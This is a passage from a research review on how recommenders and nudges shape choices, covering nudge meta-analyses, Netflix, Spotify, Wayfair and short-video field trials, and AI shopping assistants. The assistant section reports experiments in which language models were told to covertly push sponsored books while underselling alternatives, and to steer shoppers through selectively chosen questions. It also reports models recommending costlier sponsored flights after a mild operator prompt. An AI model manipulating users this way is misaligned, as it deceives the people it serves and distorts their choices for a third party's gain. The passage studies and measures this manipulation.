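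The most relevant test is a 2022 music study in which Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen followed listeners whom a default setting had nudged to explore an unfamiliar genre. The effect of the default faded quickly, but the listeners' profiles moved somewhat toward the genre. This suggests that a nudge can start a new taste, but that the taste then depends on whether people like the music. It also shows that a large effect on the first day doesn't reliably predict the effect a month later.

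The effects of nudges can fade because people get used to a message or begin to resent it. Nudges can also have the opposite of their intended effect, as when a well-being nudge on a video service raised usage. Halimeh and colleagues expect more resistance to nudges in conversation, where users can question an explanation and may notice that it is meant to persuade them.

### How large the effects really are

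In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges in *The effectiveness of nudging* and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would make the desired choice without a nudge, an effect of this size raises the share to about 69 per cent, almost exactly what framing achieved with the coffee and hotels.

Later that year Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals prefer positive results, so studies in which a nudge failed are less likely to be published. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the average effect to 0.04 standard deviations, which would raise the share from 50 per cent to only about 52. The correction has to estimate how many studies are missing and what they found, so the exact figure depends on the statistical model. Effects also varied a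 great deal between studies, so some nudges may work well even though the average is close to zero.

Small samples make the problem worse. With about 134 people in each group, as in the coffee and hotel experiment, a difference usually has to reach about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant. If a nudge adds 5 points, most experiments of that size will not detect it. The few that do will report an effect more than twice its true size, and a reader of the journals would see only those few.

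In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the full records, including failed trials, of two large American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points. The average in comparable academic papers was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the gap to publication bias combined with small samples.

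Recommender experiments look more like the academic papers. The gains were 6 points for unfamiliar books, 15 for the news article with the social norm and 18 for the framed coffee and hotels. All came from single sessions in which people risked nothing. In a live shop, a message such as a sentence about landfill seems more likely to produce a gain near the government figure than one of 18 points. A gain of 1 or 2 points can still be worthwhile when the message costs almost nothing to add and millions of people see it.

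Position may be an exception. The government units mostly changed the wording and design of letters and emails, so their average effect is weak evidence about ranked lists, where a service decides what people see first on every visit. Mertens and colleagues also found larger effects from rearranging options than from changing the information people were given. Vestrum and colleagues cite reviews of work from 2008 to 2024 that place ranking and salience among the most studied ways of promoting sustainable choices. Frequent study doesn't show that a method works, but the news experiments give some reason to think that changing position does.

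## Experiments with AI assistants that promote particular products

A nudge in a ranked list reorders the items or adds a line of text to some of them. A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT can ask the shopper what she needs, choose which products to mention, and argue that one of them suits her. On a search page she can scroll down to see other products, but in a chat she may know little about the alternatives beyond what the assistant has written.

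An assistant can also supply the criteria a user judges products by. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT as helping people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". If someone starts with no criteria for a laptop and ends with several, part of their preference came from the assistant, so it is hard to tell whether the recommendation served their preference or replaced it.

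Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(user chooses x, with the promotion) − P(user chooses x, without it)

This is the baseline problem written as a formula. Outsiders rarely know the second probability, but an experimenter can arrange to know both.

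### A bookshop with random sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least weekly. Each person picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop:

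- Search placement: an ordinary search page with ten results, where the two sponsored books came first, without a label.
- Chat placement: a language model found five matching books and showed the sponsored one first, with the catalogue's own description of each.
- Persuasion: the model wrote the descriptions itself, under instructions to push readers strongly toward the sponsored book and never admit it.
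- Labelled persuasion: the model had the same goal, but readers got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
- Concealed persuasion: the model had to persuade readers without letting them notice.

In the four chat versions, each reader talked to one of five models, assigned at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235b).

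The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were on average no better or worse than the others. Readers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. With real sponsors, the effect of promotion would be harder to measure, because if publishers promoted their most popular titles and 40 per cent of readers picked one, the books' popularity might explain much of that figure.

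| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after disclosure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

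Putting sponsored books at the top of the search page had no detectable effect, since 22.4 per cent is not statistically distinguishable from 20 per cent. Position had a much larger effect in the news experiments, perhaps because people choosing a book to keep look further down a list than people skimming headlines. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference either, but telling the model to persuade users had a large effect.

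If 20 in every 100 readers would have picked a sponsored book anyway, persuasion changed the choices of about 41 of the other 80, or roughly half. The same calculation gives 44 per cent for labelled persuasion and 26 per cent for concealed persuasion.

All five models could do this, but the experiment doesn't show that they were equally good at it. In the persuasion version, the figure was 48 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. With about 80 readers per model in each group, that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

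### Praising one book and underselling the rest

Salvi and colleagues studied how the models persuaded people by having three other language models label the techniques in every description. They counted a technique only when all three agreed. In the persuasion version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, and links to the reader's stated tastes were 65 points more common. Provably false praise was rare, with a gap of 3 points.

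The assistants undersold the other books. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books than for the promoted ones, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. Underselling the alternatives predicted readers' choices better than praising the promoted books did, but this is only a correlation because the models adapted their techniques to each conversation. Underselling is also hard to notice, since a reader who sees a novel summed up in one dull line can't know that the assistant could have written an enthusiastic paragraph about it.

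In the concealed version, the models were instructed to give every book a description of similar length, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. The models had to treat the other books more fairly to avoid suspicion, which helps to explain why concealment reduced the effect from 61 to 41 per cent.

Shoppers may be able to get fairer recommendations by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) starts from an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle prompt from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Asking for a table was the most effective request users could add. It cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. One guess is that a table leaves less room for underselling because it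 has the same columns for every option. Both studies measured what models recommended, not what people then bought.

### What readers noticed

After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it favoured. Detection accuracy in the table is the average share of the books each reader named that were sponsored, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero. In the persuasion version, only 22.3 per cent of readers noticed bias, but about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, so detection accuracy was 17.9 per cent. Under concealed persuasion, readers were not significantly more likely to report bias than on the search page, even though the share of sponsored choices was nearly twice as high.

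Readers in the labelled persuasion group had received a warning and could see the word "Sponsored", but the survey asked them about bias. The 35.1 per cent may therefore leave out many who knew which books the shop was promoting but did not think of the assistant as biased. Salvi and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

More than half of readers still chose a sponsored book when the sponsorship was labelled. This was 5.7 percentage points lower than with unlabelled persuasion, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The researchers also ran the labelled and concealed versions two weeks after the other three, with new recruits, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable than the others. The label did not change how the models wrote. They still undersold the alternatives and occasionally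 presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labelled version therefore falls short of challenging readers' preferences, because readers could see that the shop was promoting a book but still lacked a fair account of the other four.

### A dollar or the book

Readers then chose between keeping the book and taking $1. About a third kept the book in every version, and the differences between versions were small enough to be chance. Readers' confidence that the book suited them was also about the same across versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had genuinely convinced readers, reasoning that people talked into a book they did not want would have taken the money.

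But nearly two thirds of readers took the money, including most of those on the search page. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone gave up their book for $2. Most readers valued their book so little to begin with that the test could hardly detect a loss of value. One would expect equal keep rates if persuasion created conviction, but also if few people in any group cared much which book they got.

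The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. Across all versions, 97 people switched from the book to the dollar and 17 switched the other way, so the share keeping the book fell from 35.6 to 31.6 per cent. It fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions. Because so few people had kept the book at first, this was a larger share of those who had. In the unlabelled persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 152 readers who had kept their book gave it up, or about one in six, compared with 10 of about 133 on the search page.

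Disclosure is a sensible way to test whether the assistant overrode people's preferences, since anyone it overrode should want to undo their choice once they learn what happened, but this version of the test is weak. Readers could exchange their book only for a dollar, not for the book they might have picked without the sales talk. The figures also include people who had chosen unsponsored books (nearly four in ten in the persuasion version), who had less to regret. Part of the fall in the keep rate may also reflect irritation with the experiment. The chat placement version used neutral descriptions throughout, yet its keep rate still fell by 3.2 points, which is not reliably different from 5.2.

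A better test would show people the same five books again, with neutral descriptions and sponsorship marked, and let them swap for free. A control group would get the same offer without being told about the steering. If sponsored choices fell from 61 per cent to nearly 20 per cent after disclosure but stayed high in the control group, the assistant had probably overridden people's existing preferences.

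### Overridden preferences or weak ones

About four in ten readers chose a sponsored book they would not otherwise have chosen, and in the unlabelled versions nobody told them why the assistant was promoting it. This fits the definition of an override, but it is less clear that these readers had a preference to override. A person who asks for fiction about the Second World War and gets five well-rated novels may have no view about which is best, and in that case the assistant formed her preference.

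Weak preferences could explain the whole result only if about half of the readers were nearly indifferent among the books and always followed the assistant. The dollar test makes that plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a reader might value all five books at less than a dollar and still clearly like one best.

Even a reader with no preference has an interest in honest descriptions. A bookseller's enthusiasm for a novel is informative because she would not rave about every book in the shop. The assistant's enthusiasm depended on a random draw, so it contained no information about the book, and its underselling of the other four deprived readers of fair descriptions of them. The evidence supports the claim that the assistants shaped many readers' choices with bad information, but it does not establish that they overrode settled preferences.

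The harm in this experiment was small because all the books were cheap and roughly matched the request. Readers spent none of their own money, made one choice, and had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop would probably read reviews, and a customer who felt misled once might distrust the assistant the next time. Other differences suggest larger effects in real shops, since an advertiser would pick its targets rather than promote books at random, and people may come to trust an assistant they use every day. All three persuasion versions used models that were strongly instructed to promote books, so the results don't show what assistants do by default.

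### Influence through the choice of question

An assistant can affect the outcome through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. Each case had two products, scored from 0 to 10 on three qualities. One language model asked the shopper which of two qualities mattered more, and the shopper answered truthfully, based on weights Li had set in advance. A separate model then recommended a product. It was given the products, the question and the answer, but was not told which product was sponsored.

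An example with headphones shows how a shopper's truthful answer can lead a recommender to the wrong product. Model A scores 9 for one quality, called sound here, and 4 for comfort, while model B scores 4 for sound and 10 for comfort. Both score 6 for battery life, and B costs slightly more. The shopper puts 68 per cent of her weight on sound, 22 per cent on comfort and 10 per cent on battery life. If the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, she says comfort and the recommender picks B, although her weights give A a value of 0.760 and B a value of 0.525.

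A second shopper, who gives comfort a weight of 68 per cent and sound 22 per cent, would give the same answer and get the same recommendation, and for him B is the better choice. The two conversations would be identical, so nobody could tell from the transcript which shopper had received a poor recommendation.

Li compared three ways of instructing the model that asked the question, over 40 cases.

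| Instruction to the questioner | Sponsored product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform gains if the sponsored product is chosen, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's best quality and leave out the rival's | 70% |

(The starting figure is 40 per cent rather than 50 because in a fifth of the cases the shopper could afford neither product.)

The mild incentive changed none of the choices. In 39 of the 40 cases, the model still asked about both qualities that distinguished the products. The explicit instruction left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The effect was the same size when a simple statistical rule made the recommendations instead of the language model, so the cause was the missing information rather than the way a language model reasons.

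Li's null result for the mild incentive looks different from the result of the flight experiment, where a gentle prompt changed most models' recommendations. The models in the flight experiment chose what to recommend, while Li's mild incentive could act only through the question. The studies also used different models and products. Li's 40 cases all follow one numerical pattern, so they can't rule out an effect of mild incentives elsewhere. Li does not suggest that any real shop gives its assistant the explicit instruction.

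In the simulation, a language model checked 20 of the steered conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor choices by the shopper's own weights. It flagged all 20 when it checked whether the question had covered the important trade-off. An auditor who read only the final recommendations would have missed the problem. Asking a second, neutral question in doubtful cases removed nearly all of the loss.

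### Advertising in working assistants

Qiu and Mei compiled the operators' official descriptions of advertising in the main assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Paid placement | Operator's description |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, for some users | Labelled, separate, no influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | A short text explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
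| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some markets inside the overview | Ads come from Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in chats | Chats may be used to personalise ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | None in its product listings | Advertisers cannot pay to appear |
| Claude | None | Advertisers do not influence responses |

OpenAI began showing ads in the United States in February 2026 to adults on ChatGPT's free tier and Go, a low-cost subscription. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with before. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes software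 that selects ads separately from the system that writes replies.

If this is accurate, ChatGPT's ads are closer to the chat placement version of the bookshop (26.8 per cent) than to persuasion. Separate software makes the claim more credible, but it is still OpenAI's own claim. Outsiders could test it by sending the same questions many times through accounts with and without ads and counting how often the answers favour advertisers. The promise also covers only what OpenAI does. Qiu and Mei point out that sellers can rewrite their product descriptions to win more recommendations from shopping assistants without paying the operator.

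Operators have a financial reason to keep expanding these systems. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) reports a 20-day live experiment in Microsoft Copilot in which new software for choosing ads raised a standard measure of ad revenue by 22 per cent and ad coverage by 74 per cent. Neither figure measures whether users ended up with better products.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of a newer format that is closer to the persuasion experiments, called Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with an assistant that the advertiser sponsors. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, on a Korean news site, that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers, and that only some American advertisers are taking part. The most similar condition in the bookshop experiment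 is labelled persuasion, in which 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book. However, users reach a sponsored agent by clicking an ad and presumably expect it to favour the company that pays for it, while the bookshop's readers were talking to what looked like the shop's general adviser.

ChatGPT's ads are also expanding into higher-stakes subjects. OpenAI at first kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August it was allowing some health and finance ads. Salvi and colleagues say their results may not extend to some purchases, including financial products. People might resist persuasion more when choosing a loan than when choosing a free novel, but a loan is also harder to judge, and a bad one costs far more.

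## Randomized trials on video streaming and short-video services

People on a live service spend their own time and sometimes their own money, unlike the readers in the bookshop experiment. Samples often run to hundreds of thousands of users, so researchers can detect differences of 1 or 2 per cent. The recommender also keeps learning during the trial, so the results include the effects of its changing recommendations. However, the company decides which trials to run, and its logs record what people did but not whether they were glad they did it.

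### Advice or mere exposure

A recommendation can raise viewing by reminding people that a film exists. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) measured how much recommendations raise viewing beyond this effect on MovieLens, the film site from the rating experiments. They followed 1,006 users for up to six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly split them into three equal groups. The site could recommend films from only the first group. Films from the second appeared, as a title and poster, in short surveys that asked what rating the user would expect to give them. Films from the third were neither recommended nor shown in the surveys.

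Users watched about 1.2 per cent of the films that were neither recommended nor shown in surveys, 1.4 per cent of those that appeared only in surveys and 3.0 per cent of those that were recommended. Recommending a film therefore increased viewing much more than showing it in a survey did. However, recommended films also stayed on the home page between surveys, and this longer exposure may explain some of the difference.

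When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating toward the site's prediction. This could be learning or anchoring, as in the earlier experiments on the site. Users also opened the details pages of recommended films about 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for other films, which is better evidence that they were thinking.

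Watching a film made users more certain what they would think of similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. If someone tries a western on the site's advice and later watches more of them, researchers can't tell from her activity log whether the recommendation created her taste for westerns or helped her find out that she likes them.

MovieLens earns nothing from what people watch, and its users in the trial had each rated more than 100 films, so they had good reason to trust the site. Recommendations from a commercial service might persuade people less.

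### Netflix with a different recommender

On a commercial service, it is hard to tell what the recommender contributes, because it suggests thrillers to people who would have looked for thrillers anyway. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, dealt with this by using the small random variations that Netflix introduces into its recommendations for exploration. Among users with similar histories, chance partly determines who sees a given title. The researchers fitted a model of choice to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million American users, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. In words, the model is

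appeal of a title = match with the user's taste + recommendation bonus + chance

The model infers a user's taste from their viewing history. It also adds a bonus to a title's appeal, which varies with the title and where it appears, such as the large billboard at the top of the page or the first 25 recommendations. Each day the user chooses the most appealing option, which may be to watch nothing on Netflix. A bonus of 1.1 would triple the odds of the user choosing the title over watching nothing, because the odds grow exponentially with appeal and e^1.1 is about 3.

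To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week randomized trial with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix recommended one category, such as series or titles in a particular language, more often and everything else less often. If the titles recommended less often lost 100 viewings in total and one of the promoted titles gained 20, that title's "diversion ratio" was 0.2. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones and accounted for 73 per cent of their variation.

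Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to simulate Netflix with other recommenders. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it is higher when a few titles account for most of the viewing.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
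| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorization is a form of collaborative filtering that Netflix relied on about ten years earlier. The recommender's contribution to engagement is 16, 12 or 4 per cent, depending on the baseline. Even with random recommendations, 84 per cent of engagement would remain, because people could still search and would still see the row of half-finished shows.

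No subscribers received recommendations from any of these replacements. The trial changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine experiments do, so it provides weaker support for predictions about replacing the whole system. Zielnicki and colleagues think the actual losses would be larger because viewers would learn to trust the recommendations less. However, they used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, which may exaggerate the current system's advantage.

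### How much of this is matching

Users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. Zielnicki and colleagues split this gap into three parts. The following numbers of views per 10,000 user-days for a title are invented, but they reproduce the published shares.

| Users | Without the recommendation | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 4 | 12 | 8 |
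| Users Netflix chose for the title | 64 | 121 | 57 |

The total gap is 117 viewings (121 − 4). Selection accounts for 60 of these (51.3 per cent), because Netflix chose people who were already more likely to watch. Exposure, the increase the recommendation would produce in average users, accounts for 8 (6.8 per cent). Targeting, the additional increase among the people Netflix chose, accounts for the remaining 49 (41.9 per cent).

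In cases of selection, Netflix recommends titles that people would have watched anyway, so it reinforces their preferences without changing their choices. The recommendation causes the other 48.7 per cent of the gap. Exposure accounts for most of the gap in simulations of random recommendations but only a small share on Netflix, which suggests that Netflix gets its results mainly by finding the right audience for each title. Moderately popular titles benefit most, because many people would like them but might not come across them.

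However, a large targeting effect does not prove that the match is good for the viewer. If a casino targeted its offers at compulsive gamblers, they would also respond far more than average people would.

The model also cannot distinguish an interested viewer from a suggestible one. It gives each title the same bonus for every user who sees it in the same place, so only users' tastes and the other titles on offer can make their responses differ. The same bonus adds more to the chance of a likely choice than to that of an unlikely one. Tripling the odds, for example, raises a 1 per cent chance to about 3 per cent and a 10 per cent chance to 25 per cent. If some viewers were easier to steer and Netflix had learned to find them, the model would wrongly count their suggestibility as taste.

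Five of the paper's six authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. They avoid claiming that viewers are better off. They expect satisfied viewers to stay subscribed, and they cite research that links engagement and variety to retention. But an extra evening of viewing could be worthwhile or could be the second phase of a visit in Kleinberg's two-self model, and either would raise the engagement figure by the same amount.

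### Variety for one listener and across listeners

Critics have worried that personalization narrows what each person consumes and that it leads everyone to the same few things. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, tested both concerns with 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, subscribers saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. For just under half of the subscribers, software chose the podcasts based on the music they had played. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own age group, gender and country.

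The personal lists raised podcast listening by 28.9 per cent, from about 0.077 to 0.099 streams per user, because more people tried a podcast at all. Holtz and colleagues measured each listener's variety with a formula called entropy:

variety = −Σ s × ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's listening in each of 13 categories. A listener who divides her time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. If she spends nine tenths of her time on comedy and the rest on news, she scores 0.33, and if she listens only to comedy, she scores 0.

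Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety in individual listening was 11.5 per cent lower with the personal lists. Listeners' mixes of categories also differed more from one another, by about 6 per cent on one measure.

The result for individuals depends on whether non-listeners are included. When they are included and given a zero, personalization raised variety by 21 per cent. Comparing only listeners can make personalization appear to reduce variety, because the personal lists drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, and someone who tries a single podcast has little chance to show variety. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either list, and still found a fall in variety. They had to infer who those people were from age, gender and length of membership, which is a rough guide.

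The trial also affected listening in parts of the app that it had not changed. Users with personal lists streamed 10.5 per cent more podcasts from search, their own libraries and other sections, and the variety of that listening was 3.3 per cent lower among those who used those sections. Holtz and colleagues saw this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. Users may also have found a podcast in their personal list and later searched for its next episode.

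The trial does not seem to have changed tastes much. After it ended, Spotify treated the two groups the same, which comes close to the fixed menu needed to test for preference shift. Over the next eleven weeks, most of the differences between the groups shrank quickly or disappeared. But the trial lasted only two weeks, a short time to acquire a taste, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of personal recommendations.

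Lee and Hosanagar had reported nearly the opposite pattern in a 2019 field experiment. Introducing a recommender left individual variety the same or slightly higher and made overall consumption more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues point out that the algorithms and settings differed, and that earlier studies counted sales of particular products, whereas their own study counted categories. The baseline probably matters too, because a bestseller list sends everyone to the same titles, so almost any personalized list will look varied by comparison.

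The Netflix simulations partly support this explanation. The current recommender spread viewing over many more titles than the popularity list did, which is consistent with the earlier Netflix experiment on superstar titles. But matrix factorization, which is also personalized, concentrated viewing almost as much as the popularity list did. Whether personalization adds variety therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. The Netflix figures don't measure whether individual viewers watched a more varied mix of titles.

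### Returned furniture as a measure of benefit

Customers can return purchases they regret, so shopping trials can provide evidence of regret that streaming logs lack. Two trials at Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer, compared personalized rankings with a list of bestsellers. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, found that customers with personalized rankings searched more and bought more. They inferred from the rankings that the algorithm gave some weight to Wayfair's profit, but estimated that it still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to customers and what customers pay for them.

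*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a later trial with 9 million customers that ran through 2020 and 2021. If a customer had clicked on blue dining chairs, the personalized version showed blue chairs first on her next visit. Customers who got this version were 10 per cent less likely to return what they bought and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. Products from small and niche sellers were also 15 per cent more likely to appear near the top.

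Returns are better evidence of benefit than clicks because people decide whether to return a chair after it has arrived and the appeal of the photograph has worn off. They are still imperfect evidence, since personalization changed who bought something as well as what they bought. Some repeat purchases were also probably more of the same chairs to complete a set. Zuber worked at Wayfair, but commercial interest alone would not easily explain the finding of fewer returns.

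Trials like these also don't measure how sellers would respond if every customer had personalized rankings, since both groups presumably faced the same prices. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, models a hotel-booking site where personalized recommendations leave consumers worse off once sellers adjust their prices. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* describes a possible reason. When each shopper's list follows her own tastes, lowering a product's price wins fewer sales by moving it up the list, so pricing software is less likely to cut prices. Neither paper shows that Wayfair's customers pay more, but both are reasons not to assume that a benefit to one customer would hold if every customer had personalized rankings.

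### A reminder to go to sleep

Spotify fixed its lists before the trial began, so the software could not react to what listeners did. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a trial in which the recommender kept learning. One of China's largest short-video services asked 28 celebrities to record clips that openly challenged viewers' behaviour by telling them it was late and they should get some sleep. Most of the clips were under 30 seconds long.

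The trial ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. The service randomly chose 10 per cent of its users and, between 1 and 5 in the morning, raised the ranking scores of the clips in their feeds. The boost stopped once a user had received a clip, so each user got at most one boosted clip, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

About 18.5 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the boosted group and overall use was 2.18 per cent higher. These are averages over the whole group, most of whom never received a reminder. If the whole effect came from people who received a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent and their overall use by 13.5 per cent.

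The increases outlasted the campaign. The weekly figures below come from a slightly different calculation, so the campaign-week figures do not quite match those above.

| Period | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No detectable change |

The effect on late-night use was clearly distinguishable from chance in all eight weeks after the campaign. The effect on overall use was significant at the 5 per cent level in only three of those weeks.

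Late-night use fell by about 2 per cent among people who had not been up late in the week before the trial. This result is only marginally statistically significant, but the message may have worked as intended on a few of them.

### How the recommender may have learned from the reminder

Luo and colleagues think the service had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It showed them little, so they had few chances to respond to it, and the low estimate went uncorrected. In their model, the recommender combines its old estimate with new evidence:

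new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × observed interest

The weight w is larger when the evidence is more informative. Changing the recommendation policy has drawbacks, so the service changes it only if the estimate has moved by more than a threshold.

Suppose celebrity content would ideally make up 0.6 of a user's feed, but the recommender's estimate is 0.2. (Real shares are far smaller.) Ordinary browsing reveals little about this interest, so w is 0.1 and the new estimate is 0.24. The change of 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.1, so the feed stays the same. Then the campaign shows the user a celebrity video, and the user watches to the end. If this raises w to 0.5, the new estimate is 0.4 and the service changes the feed. When the campaign ends, the boost disappears but the estimate stays at 0.4. The feed is now closer to what holds the user's attention, so the user watches more.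 Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

The feeds changed roughly as this account predicts. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9 per cent higher than in the comparison group, and the shares going to anime and sports were 2.5 and 1.3 per cent higher. The shares going to cars, books and farming were lower. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in users' feeds before the trial.

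### Novelty, persuasion and habit

Late-night use was higher for eight weeks, with changes across many kinds of video. Neither novelty nor persuasion explains this pattern well. A novelty effect should have centred on the clips themselves and ended with the campaign. If the clips had persuaded people that late-night viewing was more fun than they had thought, the effect should have faded as people forgot the message.

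A more serious possibility is that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the service recommended from what users did with it:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

The share played rose in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to how close the category was to celebrity entertainment. Advertising should have raised it mostly for videos related to celebrities, but only the recommendations followed that pattern. The clips also had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, so they probably did not just make people fonder of the service.

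These tests count against advertising as the explanation, but habit is harder to rule out. Someone who stays up until 3 a.m. for a week may keep doing so for a while, and the gain fell from 14 to under 4 per cent over two months, which looks a lot like a fading habit. Luo and colleagues reply that people acting from habit would repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed. However, the service uses the time of day to rank videos. If people watched more at night for any reason, their feeds might have filled with night-time material, and the extra viewing would then have caused the change in the mix.

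The changes in recommendations also look too small to explain so much extra viewing. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose from about 2.03 to 2.06 per cent of recommendations, or about one extra video every eight days for a typical user. Games gained more than celebrity entertainment, although the recommender had supposedly discovered an interest in celebrities. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. That would help explain why people played more of the videos they were shown, but the researchers infer this improvement only from the viewing figures.

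The evidence only weakly supports their prediction about which users would be affected most. They expected celebrity recommendations to change most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of them, since the service would have the most left to learn about these users. The estimated effects do peak in this group, at 1.1 and 1.7 per cent, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

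The trial is good evidence that the campaign backfired, fairly good evidence that more than novelty was involved, and weaker evidence that the recommender's learning was the main cause. It is surprising that a single short clip could nearly double someone's late-night viewing, so another service should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect. The comparison would understate the effect if the service applied some of what it learned from boosted users to everyone.

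A service could test Luo and colleagues' explanation by showing the reminder to two groups of users and excluding one group's responses from the recommender's training data. If late-night use rose only in the group whose responses were included, their explanation would be right. If it rose equally in both groups, the cause would be the users' own reaction to the reminder. A third group could get the same message from someone who is not famous, which would show how much of the effect depends on the celebrity.

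Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between users and content, but in their model a better match is one that makes people watch more. A viewer who meant to go to bed but watched until four would count as well matched. Nobody asked the users whether they had wanted to sleep. If they did want to, the service gave them a good reason to stop and then, on this account, used their response to make stopping harder. Because the messages are meant to help people leave, keeping responses to them out of the training data would be a sensible precaution even before the cause is certain.

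## Randomized trials on social media feeds and political opinion

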